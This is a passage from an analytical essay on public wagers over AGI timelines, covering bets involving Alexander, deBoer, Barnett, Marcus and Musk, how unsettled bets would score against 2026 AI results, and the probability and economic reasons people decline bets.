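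With rescaled limits, the ten-year bet looks doubtful for Alexander. In June, the scenario he considered most likely had AGI arriving in 2031 and AI taking over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, with GDP rising sharply around the same time. Most of that comes after February 2036. He may have been more optimistic about diffusion in February, when he spoke of "a few years", or he may not have done the calculation. Either way, he was not retreating to a bet he was almost certain to win.

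Neither man suggested changing the odds, which would have been the simplest fix. If deBoer had put up his $5,000 against $500, Alexander would have needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even, and deBoer 91%. A sceptic who thinks all talk of imminent upheaval is hysteria should be willing to accept those odds. Caplan has a bet of this kind with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who works on AI risk. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if by the end of 2044 the world economy has in some year been at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky needs only a one-in-six chance of winning to break even. They agreed that Caplan would judge the outcome, so Karnofsky has to trust him to some extent.

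Karnofsky's 20 years are twice what Alexander asked for. In a separate exchange on a forum, a questioner asked someone with dramatic forecasts to bet cash on a prediction for before 2028, to find out "what you actually believe and what is just sensationalised." The forecaster was "less sure about pre 2028 bets" and instead offered to bet that US growth would exceed 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. Believers in early AGI seem to prefer long bets on the economy. They may expect the technology to arrive some years before it affects output, or they may want to delay the day when anyone can prove them wrong. A long counter-offer does not help an observer choose between these explanations, but published probabilities do, and Alexander's mostly support the first.

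### What traders made of the terms

In February 2026, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on the full set of conditions. Kling's estimate, according to one of his readers, was 60%. At 61%, an even bet of $5,000 would have been worth $1,100 to deBoer on average, so the traders' odds supported Alexander's view that he should not accept the bet.

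The traders' price of 61% for the whole set is hard to reconcile with the prices of the separate conditions unless those conditions tend to fail together. A commenter on Manifold noted that 17 independent conditions at 90% each would all hold only 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷). Multiplying the actual prices in the table gives about 8%. The whole set can't be more likely to hold than its least likely condition, which was priced at 71%, so 61% is close to the maximum possible.

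The same prices show how closely the failures would have to be linked. The 17 chances of failure add up to 2.3, so traders expected an average of 2.3 conditions to fail. But they saw only a 39% chance that any would fail, which means that when something does fail, the average number of failures must be 2.3 / 0.39, or about six. Taken literally, the prices imply that the economy either stays within every limit or breaks about six at once, which is roughly what would happen in a real upheaval, whether AI or a depression caused it.

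It may be a mistake to take these prices so literally, because they are in play money, come from two separate markets, and give traders little reason to tie up funds until 2029 to push a 92% price to 99%. One trader thought that no condition had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, with the possible exception of the one on occupational categories. If that is right, most of the prices in the table are too low, and the 61% largely reflects doubt about how to read the Bureau's categories. Another trader refused to trade because Alexander could win on a few lay-offs that proved little, and deBoer could win even after unprecedented growth.

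### An open offer that filled up

An open offer has no single target, so critics can't accuse anyone in particular of avoiding it. In spring 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study AI forecasting, made one in reply to a forum post. The post had urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm about AGI arriving soon. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the post was strongly overstated and feared it would push people to act hastily. They offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

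Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven events that they thought would come before or alongside AGI. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes several of them, including scores above 80% on every part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and above 90% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The list also included a single training run on $1 billion worth of hardware, a robot that could load and empty a dishwasher at close to human speed, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. The pair offered to bet at even odds that at most one of the seven would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3:1 in their favour that at most one would happen by the start of 2030. For people who found eight years too long to wait, they suggested a chain of two-year contracts.

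Two people accepted. A user called Tomás B. took the even bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger, a former machine-learning engineer, took the longer one, risking $1,500 to win $500, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Barnett said he expected to lose to Helm-Burger, but he bet anyway because he needed only a 25% chance to break even and thought his chance was higher.

Within months, Google announced Minerva, a model that solved more than half of the MATH problems, and Barnett cut his estimates to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the latter exactly his break-even. He had taken other people's word that the problems were hard, but when he read them, he found that many needed only a formula and some arithmetic. He also noticed that the previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. He conceded in March 2023,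 and Besiroglu conceded that December.

Looking back, Barnett called the bet "really bad" even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. He was surprised that more people hadn't wanted to bet, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen how poor the predictions were. If he is right, believers were passing up a good bet, and an observer in 2022 would have been wrong to take the few acceptances as a sign that they were bluffing.

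But he was partly responsible for the shortage, because two $500 stakes used up the whole $1,000. At least one reader complained that others had got there first. Someone else offered to make the same bet at almost any size, with better odds for the other side.

Readers who declined gave several reasons. One calculated that winning the 2030 bet would return 33% on money locked up for eight years, which is under 4% a year and less than that reader expected from an index fund. Several said that money would be worth little after AGI. Another objected that the original post gave AGI only about a 30% chance by 2030, so its author could consistently refuse a bet that needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Barnett answered that his seven events fell well short of AGI and should therefore be much likelier. That was a fair reply, and the quick progress on MATH supported it, though it also hurt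 his side of the bet.

The post's author retracted the post after the offer appeared, saying that it had not been constructive and that the bet showed what constructive dialogue looked like. The author was not one of the two people who bet, so the challenge changed someone's public position even though the person it was aimed at never put up any money.

Barnett himself later refused a bet when a reader proposed a second one with something harder in place of MATH. He explained that he had been careless the first time and did not currently want to do the work of finding a good replacement. His refusal does not suggest that he was hiding his beliefs, because he had just published his probabilities and was about to lose money on them.

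### When believers challenge sceptics

Helm-Burger also offered to bet against the analyst Samo Burja, who had said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI arriving in perhaps 20 to 50 years, but not in the next five. Helm-Burger had left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety and could not afford an impressive stake, so he offered long odds instead. He would pay $1,000 if AGI did not arrive within five years, and Burja would pay $100 if it did. A Metaculus question would decide the result.

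There is no public record of a reply from Burja. At those odds, he would have expected to profit if he saw more than a 9% chance of five years passing without AGI, and he had publicly predicted that they would. A critic who applied the sincerity inference here would have to conclude that Burja secretly thought AGI was more than 90% likely to arrive within five years, which is absurd. He may never have seen the post, or he may not have thought $100 in five years' time was worth replying for. The same explanations could apply to Musk's silence, although Marcus's challenge was much more widely publicised, so Musk is less likely to have missed it, and its terms were never as favourable to him.

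Another sceptic, a forum user who expected AGI to come late, thought a cash bet would be unfair to a believer in early AGI. If AGI came soon, the sceptic expected to be dead and would never have to pay. The two agreed to stake reputation instead, 600 imaginary points against 200, and then looked for a more specific test covering the next 12 months. The believer suggested one, but the sceptic rejected it because it might well happen without AGI being near, and neither had another to propose.

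Another sceptic has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. One believer replied that this might be too small to be worth the trouble. If the sceptic pays up front and the believer repays later, the two sides also have to agree on an interest rate. The sceptic wanted more than a proposed 4.5% a year because he expected about 10% from shares. Over five years, $10,000 grows to about $12,500 at the lower rate and $16,100 at the higher, so the interest rate alone could put the two sides $3,600 apart.

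Alexander's colleagues at the AI Futures Project were the believers most willing to bet. After publishing *AI 2027*, the group asked sceptics to challenge its members to bets, and many did. One of deBoer's readers described a bet he had made with the team, due to be settled in 2030. He wins if US real GDP growth never averages more than 20% a year over a five-year period. He set that threshold at one and a half times the highest five-year average on record, which was about 13.3% for the period to 1943. For the team to win, the economy would have to grow to about two and a half times its size in five years.

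The reader did not give the stakes, so his account does not show how likely the team thought such growth was. He wrote "when they were accepting them", which suggests that the team has stopped accepting bets, though he gave no reason. Still, deBoer meant his challenge to test whether AI boosters believed their own predictions, and by then people who had worked on the scenario had been accepting bets on theirs for months.

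### Szegedy and Marcus

The AI researcher Christian Szegedy and Gary Marcus discussed a bet in October 2022, and the subject came up again in October 2026, but there is no public record that they agreed on one. Szegedy was chief scientist at Morph Labs when he appeared on TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). He works on autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary written mathematics into logic that a computer can check. This is very close to the fifth task Marcus had set for Musk a few months before the 2022 discussion, so he and Szegedy could have based a precise bet on it.

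Marcus and Brundage published the terms of their bet, but no comparable terms exist between Szegedy and Marcus, so neither man can collect from the other. Their exchange belongs with the lapsed negotiations, regardless of whose forecast proves better.

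## Who would have won the bets that were never made

Musk would have lost the bet that Marcus offered him in April 2024. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. To win under the terms in *superhuman agi is not nigh*, Marcus needed only one intellectual task on which the best people still beat AI, and one of his examples was writing a biography without inventing facts. In September 2026 Marcus still listed making things up among the failings of current AI. If AI had that failing then, it surely had it at the end of 2025.

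Marcus was judging his own bet, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running record of public predictions, also marks Musk's prediction as missed. Musk came close to conceding the point on 31 August 2026, when he predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. That is a higher standard than the one he set in 2024, so it isn't a full admission, but he would probably have said so if he thought AI had already overtaken every individual human. His best defence would have been that "smarter" never meant better at everything, and he could have argued that for years because the two had no agreed terms or judge.

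The October 2024 offer would have had the same result. This time Musk's claim also covered physical work, and the later of his two dates passed in October 2026. A few weeks earlier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was close to 1% as productive as a person. The outcome of the August 2026 offer depends on what AI can do at the end of 2027, so nobody can tell yet who would have won.

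### The 2022 offer so far

The $500,000 offer of 2022 would also still be running, and Musk would probably be ahead. To win, he would need AI to manage three of five tasks in 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus thought that very likely even before the advances of 2026. The table shows how likely they thought AI was to manage each task before 2030. The figures come from Barnett's page on the cook, Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* and Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

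| Task | Chance before 2030 | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a film | 99% | December 2024 |
| Answer questions about a novel | 99% | January 2025 |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | 26% | December 2024 |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 88% | October 2024 |
| Convert published proofs | 90% | January 2025 |
| More than two of the five | 96% | January 2025 |

If the forecasters were right about films and novels, Musk would need only one success from the other three tasks. If the tasks are independent, the separate forecasts imply about a 99% chance of at least three successes. The forecasters' own figure is slightly lower, at 96%, perhaps because one strict judge could reject several tasks for the same reason. Metaculus wrote its own criteria, so these are not quite forecasts of what a judge would have decided under Marcus's letter.

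### Proofs

The evidence from 2026 is strongest for proofs. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took people months to verify. Claude's version has 13 million lines and includes proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

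Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had started a community project in 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), on his blog, he congratulated Anthropic and noted that the theorem had been the last one outstanding on a well-known list of 100 formalization challenges. He also explained that Claude's proof followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, whereas he had been formalizing a more modern proof. That detail helps Musk's case, because Marcus had asked for AI that converts proofs from the existing literature, and Claude converted one of the hardest.

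Two months later Anthropic repeated the job far more quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced the formal proof. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, they took 30 hours, with one agent in charge of the other 999 and no human directing them. Martin writes that the September team had only dozens of agents.

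A judge could still object that Marcus wrote "arbitrary proofs", whereas Anthropic chose a famous theorem, and a success on a chosen theorem is weak evidence of how often AI fails on others. Marcus raised a similar problem in October 2026, after OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics. He complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the system's failure rate.

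People who tried to define "arbitrary" proposed very different tests. The trader behind Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* would accept an AI that could convert at least 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics categories of arXiv, a server for research papers. Marcus and Brundage later required 20 successes on 20 papers. An AI that succeeded on 75% of papers would pass the trader's test but would have only a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of converting all 20. It would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance. Some published proofs are also wrong, so unless the judges made an exception, an AI could fail because of a serious mistake in one paper rather than any weakness of its own.

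Even so, the objection is much weaker now. Most papers are far easier to convert than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The usual obstacle is that nobody has yet formalized the results a paper relies on, but that was true of Fermat too, and Claude had to develop several large areas of theory. Marcus's 2022 terms set no limit on cost and did not forbid human help. A judge using those terms would probably count this task in Musk's favor today, and almost certainly by 2029.

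### Code

The coding task is harder to score because it requires bug-free code, a standard that human programmers don't meet. One reader of Marcus's letter asked whether the AI had to write all 10,000 lines in one go, without testing and fixing them, and doubted that anyone could do that. On a literal reading, Musk might never win this task, however good AI became. The trader who asked only that the code have no more bugs than a person's version set a much more sensible standard.

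AI has become good at writing large programs. According to a launch report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, wrote an operating system from scratch. That fits Marcus's rule against gluing libraries together. But the report is sensational and not always careful. It says AI had independently proved Fermat's Last Theorem for the first time, though Imperatrice points out that the proof was not new. A launch demonstration also can't establish that software has no bugs.

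Marcus also wanted the AI to work from an ordinary-language description or a conversation with a non-expert. *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's mid-year check on earlier predictions, considers a small version of this task, in which AI makes a simple story game with two hours of play from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models judged that AI had probably done this already, citing games on sale that their makers say were created almost entirely with AI. The forecaster suspected most of those makers had given more than one paragraph of guidance, but thought a good general-purpose agent could probably do the task.

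Claude's Fermat proof is also relevant to this task because it is written in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Its 13 million lines are therefore in one sense error-free code, at 1,300 times the length Marcus specified. The proof isn't a program that a non-expert asked for, so it doesn't meet his terms. But in 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning still lacked tools for writing verifiable code, and that Musk would probably need someone to solve that problem to win. AI can now write such code on a very large scale. The remaining difficulty is stating precisely what an ordinary program should do, so that a computer can check it.

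### Films and novels

The forecasts for films and novels are much firmer than the evidence. Metaculus forecasters were almost certain that AI would manage both tasks, and traders on Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* gave the novel task a 96% chance in April 2025. But there is no public record of a trial that followed Marcus's wording, with a new film or novel and an agreed judge. One reader of his letter thought AI had already passed both when Google's Gemini 1.5 and a new version of Claude could take in much longer inputs at once. Longer inputs removed a practical obstacle, but a model that can take in a whole novel may still misread it.

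A judge would have to decide what "reliably" means. An AI that answers 99% of questions about a novel correctly would still have about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in a 50-question exam (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If one invented scene is enough to fail, a very good reader could fail often. Marcus's complaint in 2026 that machines still make things up suggests that he would be strict. But his definition of AGI supports a more lenient standard, because it required reliability comparable to a human's, and people also forget characters and muddle plots.

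This kind of success is easy to claim too early. Scott Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a three-year bet he made in June 2022 on whether AI could draw pictures that matched five detailed prompts. He declared victory after three months, but his readers objected, and professional raters at a data-labelling company decided against him. He waited out the term, and in 2025 the official judge agreed that he had won. Similarly, someone who says today that AI understands films could be wrong on strict terms and still win comfortably by 2029.

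### Cooking

Cooking is the only one of the five that forecasters expected AI to fail. In December 2024 they put the chance of success before 2030 at 26%, though Barnett's page shows a wide range of opinion, from 12% to 54%. The test is demanding. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* requires a robot to make at least 20 proper dishes from an ordinary cookbook, in at least three kitchens that it did not see in training. The robot may spend up to a week learning where things are. It may take at most 130% of a professional cook's time and fail at most 1% of the time.

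Verifying the limit on failures would require testing the robot on many dishes. A robot that failed on 5% of dishes would still have a 36% chance of making 20 in a row without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, a judge would need to see about 300 dishes in a row without a failure. Marcus asked only for a "competent cook", however, and a judge might accept a less reliable one.

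Brooks's remark suggests that robots were far from meeting either standard in September 2026. Traders on Manifold's *gary marcus 2029 ai predications* were more hopeful. In March 2026 they gave a 32% chance that full-sized humanoid home robots would still be demonstrations in 2029, which leaves 68% for wide release or something close to it. However, a robot can be on sale without being able to cook, and Musk could win without one.

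### One system or several

Marcus clarified in 2024 that a single system must do at least three of the tasks. The events of 2026 make this requirement less of a problem for Musk than it looked. For the first Fermat proof, Anthropic used an internal research model on a platform called Prove2Me. For the second, Martin reports that the agents had only general tools and a shared database. They ran on Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that the public can use, and the same underlying model wrote the operating system.

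The 1,000 agents all ran the same model, and Marcus's purpose was to rule out a collection of separate specialists, so they can reasonably be counted as one system, though someone could argue that they are 1,000. If Fable 5.2 or a successor can also explain a new novel and a new film to a judge's satisfaction, one system would have done the three tasks Musk needed, without the cooking or bug-free code tasks.

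### "Approximately zero"

Marcus would dispute this score. On 2 September 2026, he wrote that the number AI had solved of the ten later challenges in his bet with Miles Brundage "still looks to be approximately zero". Metaculus forecasters had put a 96% chance on three of his five original tasks. Both statements can be right, partly because the forecasters were talking about 2030 and Marcus about 2026.

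The list of ten challenges is also harder. It includes a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, and AI would have to produce at least one of these to reach the required eight. The deadline for the ten is also two years earlier. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage, on the same page that showed the 96%. They evidently thought that AI would pass the easier test and probably fail the harder one.

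But four tasks appear on both lists: films, novels, code and proofs. If AI has already done three of them, it has done at least three on the later list, unless the newer wording changes the result. The film task, for example, now requires the AI to know when to laugh and to write a summary with no spoilers and nothing made up, so a judge could pass an AI on the 2022 version and fail it on this one. No judge has ruled on any of the tasks, so someone who says that Musk has already won and someone who says that AI has solved none of the ten mostly disagree about how strict to be.

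Marcus also had unlucky timing, publishing two days before Anthropic released the Fermat proof and about two months before the 30-hour version. On 15 September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that AI's wonders had accelerated that summer and autumn, and that AI could now solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A judge might well count that as a Nobel-calibre discovery if AI did it with little human help. By December 2026, "approximately zero" was too low a count for at least the proof task, even if nobody had yet run the test on 20 papers.

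Aaronson criticizes people who say that a feat would change their minds and then, once AI manages it, ask for another. The criticism only partly fits Marcus. He wrote down his tasks in advance and kept most of them, and the 2024 list was harder partly because it served a different bet. He would deserve the criticism if he refused to credit AI with a task after it had met his published terms. Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose concerns led to the 20-paper test, has shown how to avoid that by conceding an agreed bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026.

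### What a win would have shown

Whether a target accepts a bet does not show whether the challenger's forecast is good. Musk did not respond to the offers of 2022 or 2024, though he now looks likely to have won the first bet and would have lost the second. Anyone who took his silence in 2022 as a sign that Marcus was right about the technology would have been wrong about at least the proofs. This does not show that Musk was sincere, since people can turn out to be right about things they said carelessly.

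A win for Musk in 2029 would not show that AGI had arrived either. Marcus argued in 2022 that an AI that could do only one or two of the tasks would not count as general, but that does not mean an AI that could do three would. An AI could win the bet by explaining films, discussing novels and converting proofs, and still be unable to run a small office for a week. Marcus made a related point about the OpenAI results in October 2026, writing that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers.

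Forecasters have treated the two questions separately. A Metaculus page from June 2026 gives June 2028 as the median date for the first "weakly general" AI, with a range extending to March 2032. Many of its 1,700 forecasters therefore expected even weakly general AI to arrive after 2030. The bet could also have failed in the other direction, with AGI arriving but not meeting the bet's terms. One reader of Marcus's letter pointed out that AGI might arrive before any robot is dexterous enough to cook, and that a program far better than any human at writing software might still leave a bug in 10,000 lines. Another reader asked whether an average person off the street could do three of the five tasks.

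## What a refusal shows about belief, in theory

The outcome of a bet can't settle whether the target was sincere. A refusal might, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much it should count. Call a speaker sincere if they believe a claim about as strongly as they stated it. An observer starts with some odds that the speaker is sincere and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

odds after refusal = odds before × (chance that a sincere speaker refuses / chance that an insincere speaker refuses)

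If both kinds of speaker refuse about equally often, the ratio is close to 1 and the refusal changes little.

Suppose an observer thinks it 70% likely that a speaker is sincere, which is odds of 7 to 3. A stranger then publicly challenges the speaker to a bet. If sincere speakers ignore or refuse such challenges 95% of the time and insincere ones 99%, either response multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and the observer's estimate falls only to 69%. Suppose instead that the two sides have already agreed on terms, and that sincere speakers then back out 30% of the time and insincere ones 90%. Backing out multiplies the original odds by one third, and the estimate falls from 70% to 44%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for people like Musk.

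With the same rates, an acceptance would raise the figure to 92% in the first case and 94% in the second. When a stranger makes the challenge, acceptance is much stronger evidence than refusal because it is much rarer. The observer's possible final figures, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the original 70%, so a very likely result can't move the figure far.

In April 2024 one of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on whether Musk would take the million-dollar bet. By Marcus's account, 93% thought he would not, including Marcus himself. Suppose the chance of refusal was 93% and the starting probability that Musk was sincere is again 70%. Even if only a sincere Musk would ever have accepted, his refusal could lower that probability only to 0.63 / 0.93, or 68%.

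### Why a believer may refuse

The ratio stays close to 1 because sincere speakers have many reasons to refuse. Often the odds require more confidence than the speaker claimed. Musk introduced his 2024 prediction with "My guess is", and a guess at a date is often a median, meaning the date by which the speaker thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive. A challenger who copies the date from a prediction and proposes even money may therefore be offering an honest forecaster no expected profit. This excuse fits the 2024 offer better than the one in 2022, when Musk had said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, which suggests he thought it more likely than not.

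Strict terms can also lead a believer to refuse a bet. Suppose someone is 70% sure that AGI will arrive by the deadline, but sees only a 70% chance that a judge would find the terms met if it did. Their chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so they should turn down an even bet even though they expect AGI by the deadline. Marcus said he would have refused his own 2024 bet in Musk's place because he thought it was so hard for Musk to win.

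The stake may also be too small to matter. For someone worth $100 billion, $1 million is the same share of wealth as $1 is for someone worth $100,000. If the billionaire is 70% sure of winning at even money, the expected profit is $400,000, equivalent to 40 cents for the other person, and hardly anyone would bother with a contract for that amount. Challengers can't easily raise the stake, because they have to be able to afford to lose. There may be no sum large enough to interest Musk that Marcus could pay.

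Long bets tie up money. Marcus's 2022 bet would have run for about seven years. If both sides had paid their stakes into an account without interest, the winner would have doubled their money, but an ordinary investment returning 5% a year would have grown by 41%. The believer would have needed a 70% chance of winning (1.41 / 2) to do better on average with the bet. At 10% a year, they would have needed 97%. The two sides could instead have kept their money until the end, but then each would have had to trust the other to pay.

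AGI might also change what money is worth. A believer who wins the bet collects the winnings after AGI arrives. If they expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them by then, their break-even probability on an even bet rises from 50% to 67%. If they expect it to keep only a tenth of its value, the break-even probability is 91%.

A sceptic can avoid that problem by paying first. In a bet agreed in 2024, a sceptic gave €10,000 to a campaign to pause AI, which a believer in imminent catastrophe supported. The believer promised to pay back double, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were still alive at the end of 2027. Doubling the money in about three years and eight months is like borrowing at 21% a year above inflation, and some onlookers told the believer that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. A believer who can get a cheaper loan has a sound reason to refuse this kind of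 bet, however sure they are that catastrophe is near.

Concern for reputation can also deter a believer from betting. If AGI arrives on the date Musk gave, people will credit him whether or not he bet on it, so winning a bet would add little to his reputation. Losing one would affect it more, because people forget a vague missed prediction, while a lost bet has a date, a sum and a winner who wants to publicise it. Suppose the embarrassment is as bad as losing the stake a second time. The break-even probability of an even bet then rises to 67%, and if the terms are also as strict as in the earlier example, the believer has to be 95% sure of the claim itself. Tyler Cowen makes a more personal version of this argument on Marginal Revolution. He writes that the main reward of a small bet is pride, and that he already stakes the right amount of pride on his predictions in his own head.

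Accepting one challenge can bring many more. On Econlib, Scott Sumner imagines betting against Musk and winning, and calls the prospect a nightmare because hostile readers would bombard him with demands for other bets, some too vague to settle, and taunt him whenever he refused. Musk has far more hostile readers than Sumner. He could sensibly have a policy of ignoring all strangers, and then his silence towards any one of them would be almost no evidence of whether he believes the claim. Sam Harris's story of a million-dollar bet does not contradict this, since Harris was a friend at the time.

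A chief executive may also have legal reasons to refuse a bet. Musk runs Tesla, a listed company, and shareholders' lawyers might treat a large bet on AGI as a statement about Tesla's prospects. American securities law gives some protection to company forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but a boast backed by a million dollars fits that protection less well than a guess does. Still, there is no sign that this influenced Musk, who has made bold forecasts about Tesla's cars for years, so it is probably the weakest of these excuses.

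Finally, a believer may refuse a bet because their finances already depend on AGI. Noah Smith, whom *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes at length, argues that a bet's risk depends mainly on how it relates to the bettor's other assets. Someone with a stake in an AI company already gains if AGI arrives early and loses if it doesn't. An even bet on early AGI would add to that risk, and they would do better to take Marcus's side as insurance. Nathan Helm-Burger gave a version of this excuse in *A bet for Samo Burja*, describing the income he had given up as "already tied up in a bet against the universe."

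According to Dourado's *Some points on betting*, everyone in the economists' 2013 argument accepted that hedging can hide beliefs. They disagreed about whether a person's wider holdings are a better guide. In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan says that if they were, Cowen and Smith should be able to look at a random person's portfolio and say what that person believes. Alex Tabarrok adds that there are many more possible futures than assets. Caplan and Tabarrok are right about most beliefs, but their case is weaker for AGI because some people have put their careers and most of their savings into it. For those people, a $1,000 bet would add almost nothing to what an observer can already see.

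Insincere speakers face most of these drawbacks too, and they also expect to lose the bet, so a refusal should still count as slight evidence of insincerity.

### The offer as a warning

A target may also refuse because the offer itself looks suspicious. Philosophy, et cetera's *Shady Gambles* (2008) recommends, as a practical rule, turning down bets that other people are keen to make, since they may know something the target doesn't or have rigged the details. The suspicion disappears if a random process set the terms.

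Economists have a formal version of this advice. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who begin with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. It proves that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Cowen and Hanson, quoted by Econlib, explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If Musk hears that Marcus puts AGI by 2029 at 5%, he should treat the figure as evidence, Marcus should do the same with Musk's figure, and they should keep revising until they agree.

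Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea to bets and trades. They give an example in which one of five cases holds, with these probabilities:

| Case | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Two bettors, Ann and Ben, are considering a bet in which Ann wins $1 from Ben if the event happens and pays him $1 if it doesn't. Ann can't tell case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4. Ben can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the truth is case 3, Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely, so she wants to bet. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event one-third likely, so he wants to bet too. Both are honest, and each expects to make 33 cents on average.

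The bet falls through once each of them asks why the other would agree. In case 1 the event is 80% likely and Ben knows it, so he would refuse. If Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, she can therefore conclude that it is case 2, where she has only a 25% chance of winning. So she refuses whenever she sees "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Ben refuses whenever he sees "4 or 5". In case 3, Ann has seen "3 or 4". Ben would refuse in case 4, so if he accepts, it must be case 3, and her chance of winning is only 50%. She no longer expects a profit, so she refuses if she dislikes risk at all.

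Ann's own evidence still makes the event two-thirds likely, and she could honestly say so in public. She refuses an even bet on it because any opponent's acceptance would be bad news for her. In a footnote, Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

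Someone in Musk's position who relies on this defence should also become less confident of the prediction, and should say so. Ann can state her view before she knows what Ben thinks, but the target of a bet challenge already knows that someone wants the other side.

The theorem's conclusion is also too strong to describe arguments about AGI, since it implies that Marcus and Brundage should never have bet. Milgrom and Stokey assume that nobody starts out with a reason to trade, such as a need for insurance, that nobody enjoys risk, and that it is common knowledge that both sides find the trade acceptable. They also assume "concordant" beliefs, which means that people may disagree about how likely an event is but must agree about what evidence to expect if it were going to happen and if it weren't.

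The last assumption fails badly here. Marcus and Musk can both see what current AI does but disagree about what it means. In 2024 Musk treated the rapid growth of AI hardware as a sign that AGI was near, while Marcus thought that more hardware would not supply the missing techniques. Milgrom and Stokey show that when all the evidence is public, people have a reason to trade if they disagree on how strongly it favours each outcome. Each side may also think the other is a crank, in which case neither would take an offer to bet as a sign that the other knows more.

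Marcus's offers also revealed little about his opinions, because he had been publishing predictions about the limits of neural networks since 2001. Musk had better reason to be wary of the terms. Marcus chose the five tasks in 2022 after years of thinking about what is hard for AI, and a busy executive could reasonably have suspected a catch without looking for it.

### Refusing both sides

A frustrated challenger may tell someone who won't bet on AGI to bet against it instead. Standard theory supports this demand. If a person has a single probability for an event and one side of a bet is worth −$100 to them, the other side must be worth $100, so they should always be willing to take one or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's account of rational belief assumed that someone unwilling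 to buy a bet at a given price must be happy to sell it at that price. C.A.B. Smith questioned the assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later developed a large theory without it.

In that theory, a person may have a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose a forecaster can say only that the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 20% and 60%, and a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by then. A cautious forecaster will buy the ticket only for less than $20, which is a good price even if the lowest figure is right, and will sell it only for more than $60. An even bet corresponds to a price of $50, which is between those limits, so the forecaster refuses both sides.

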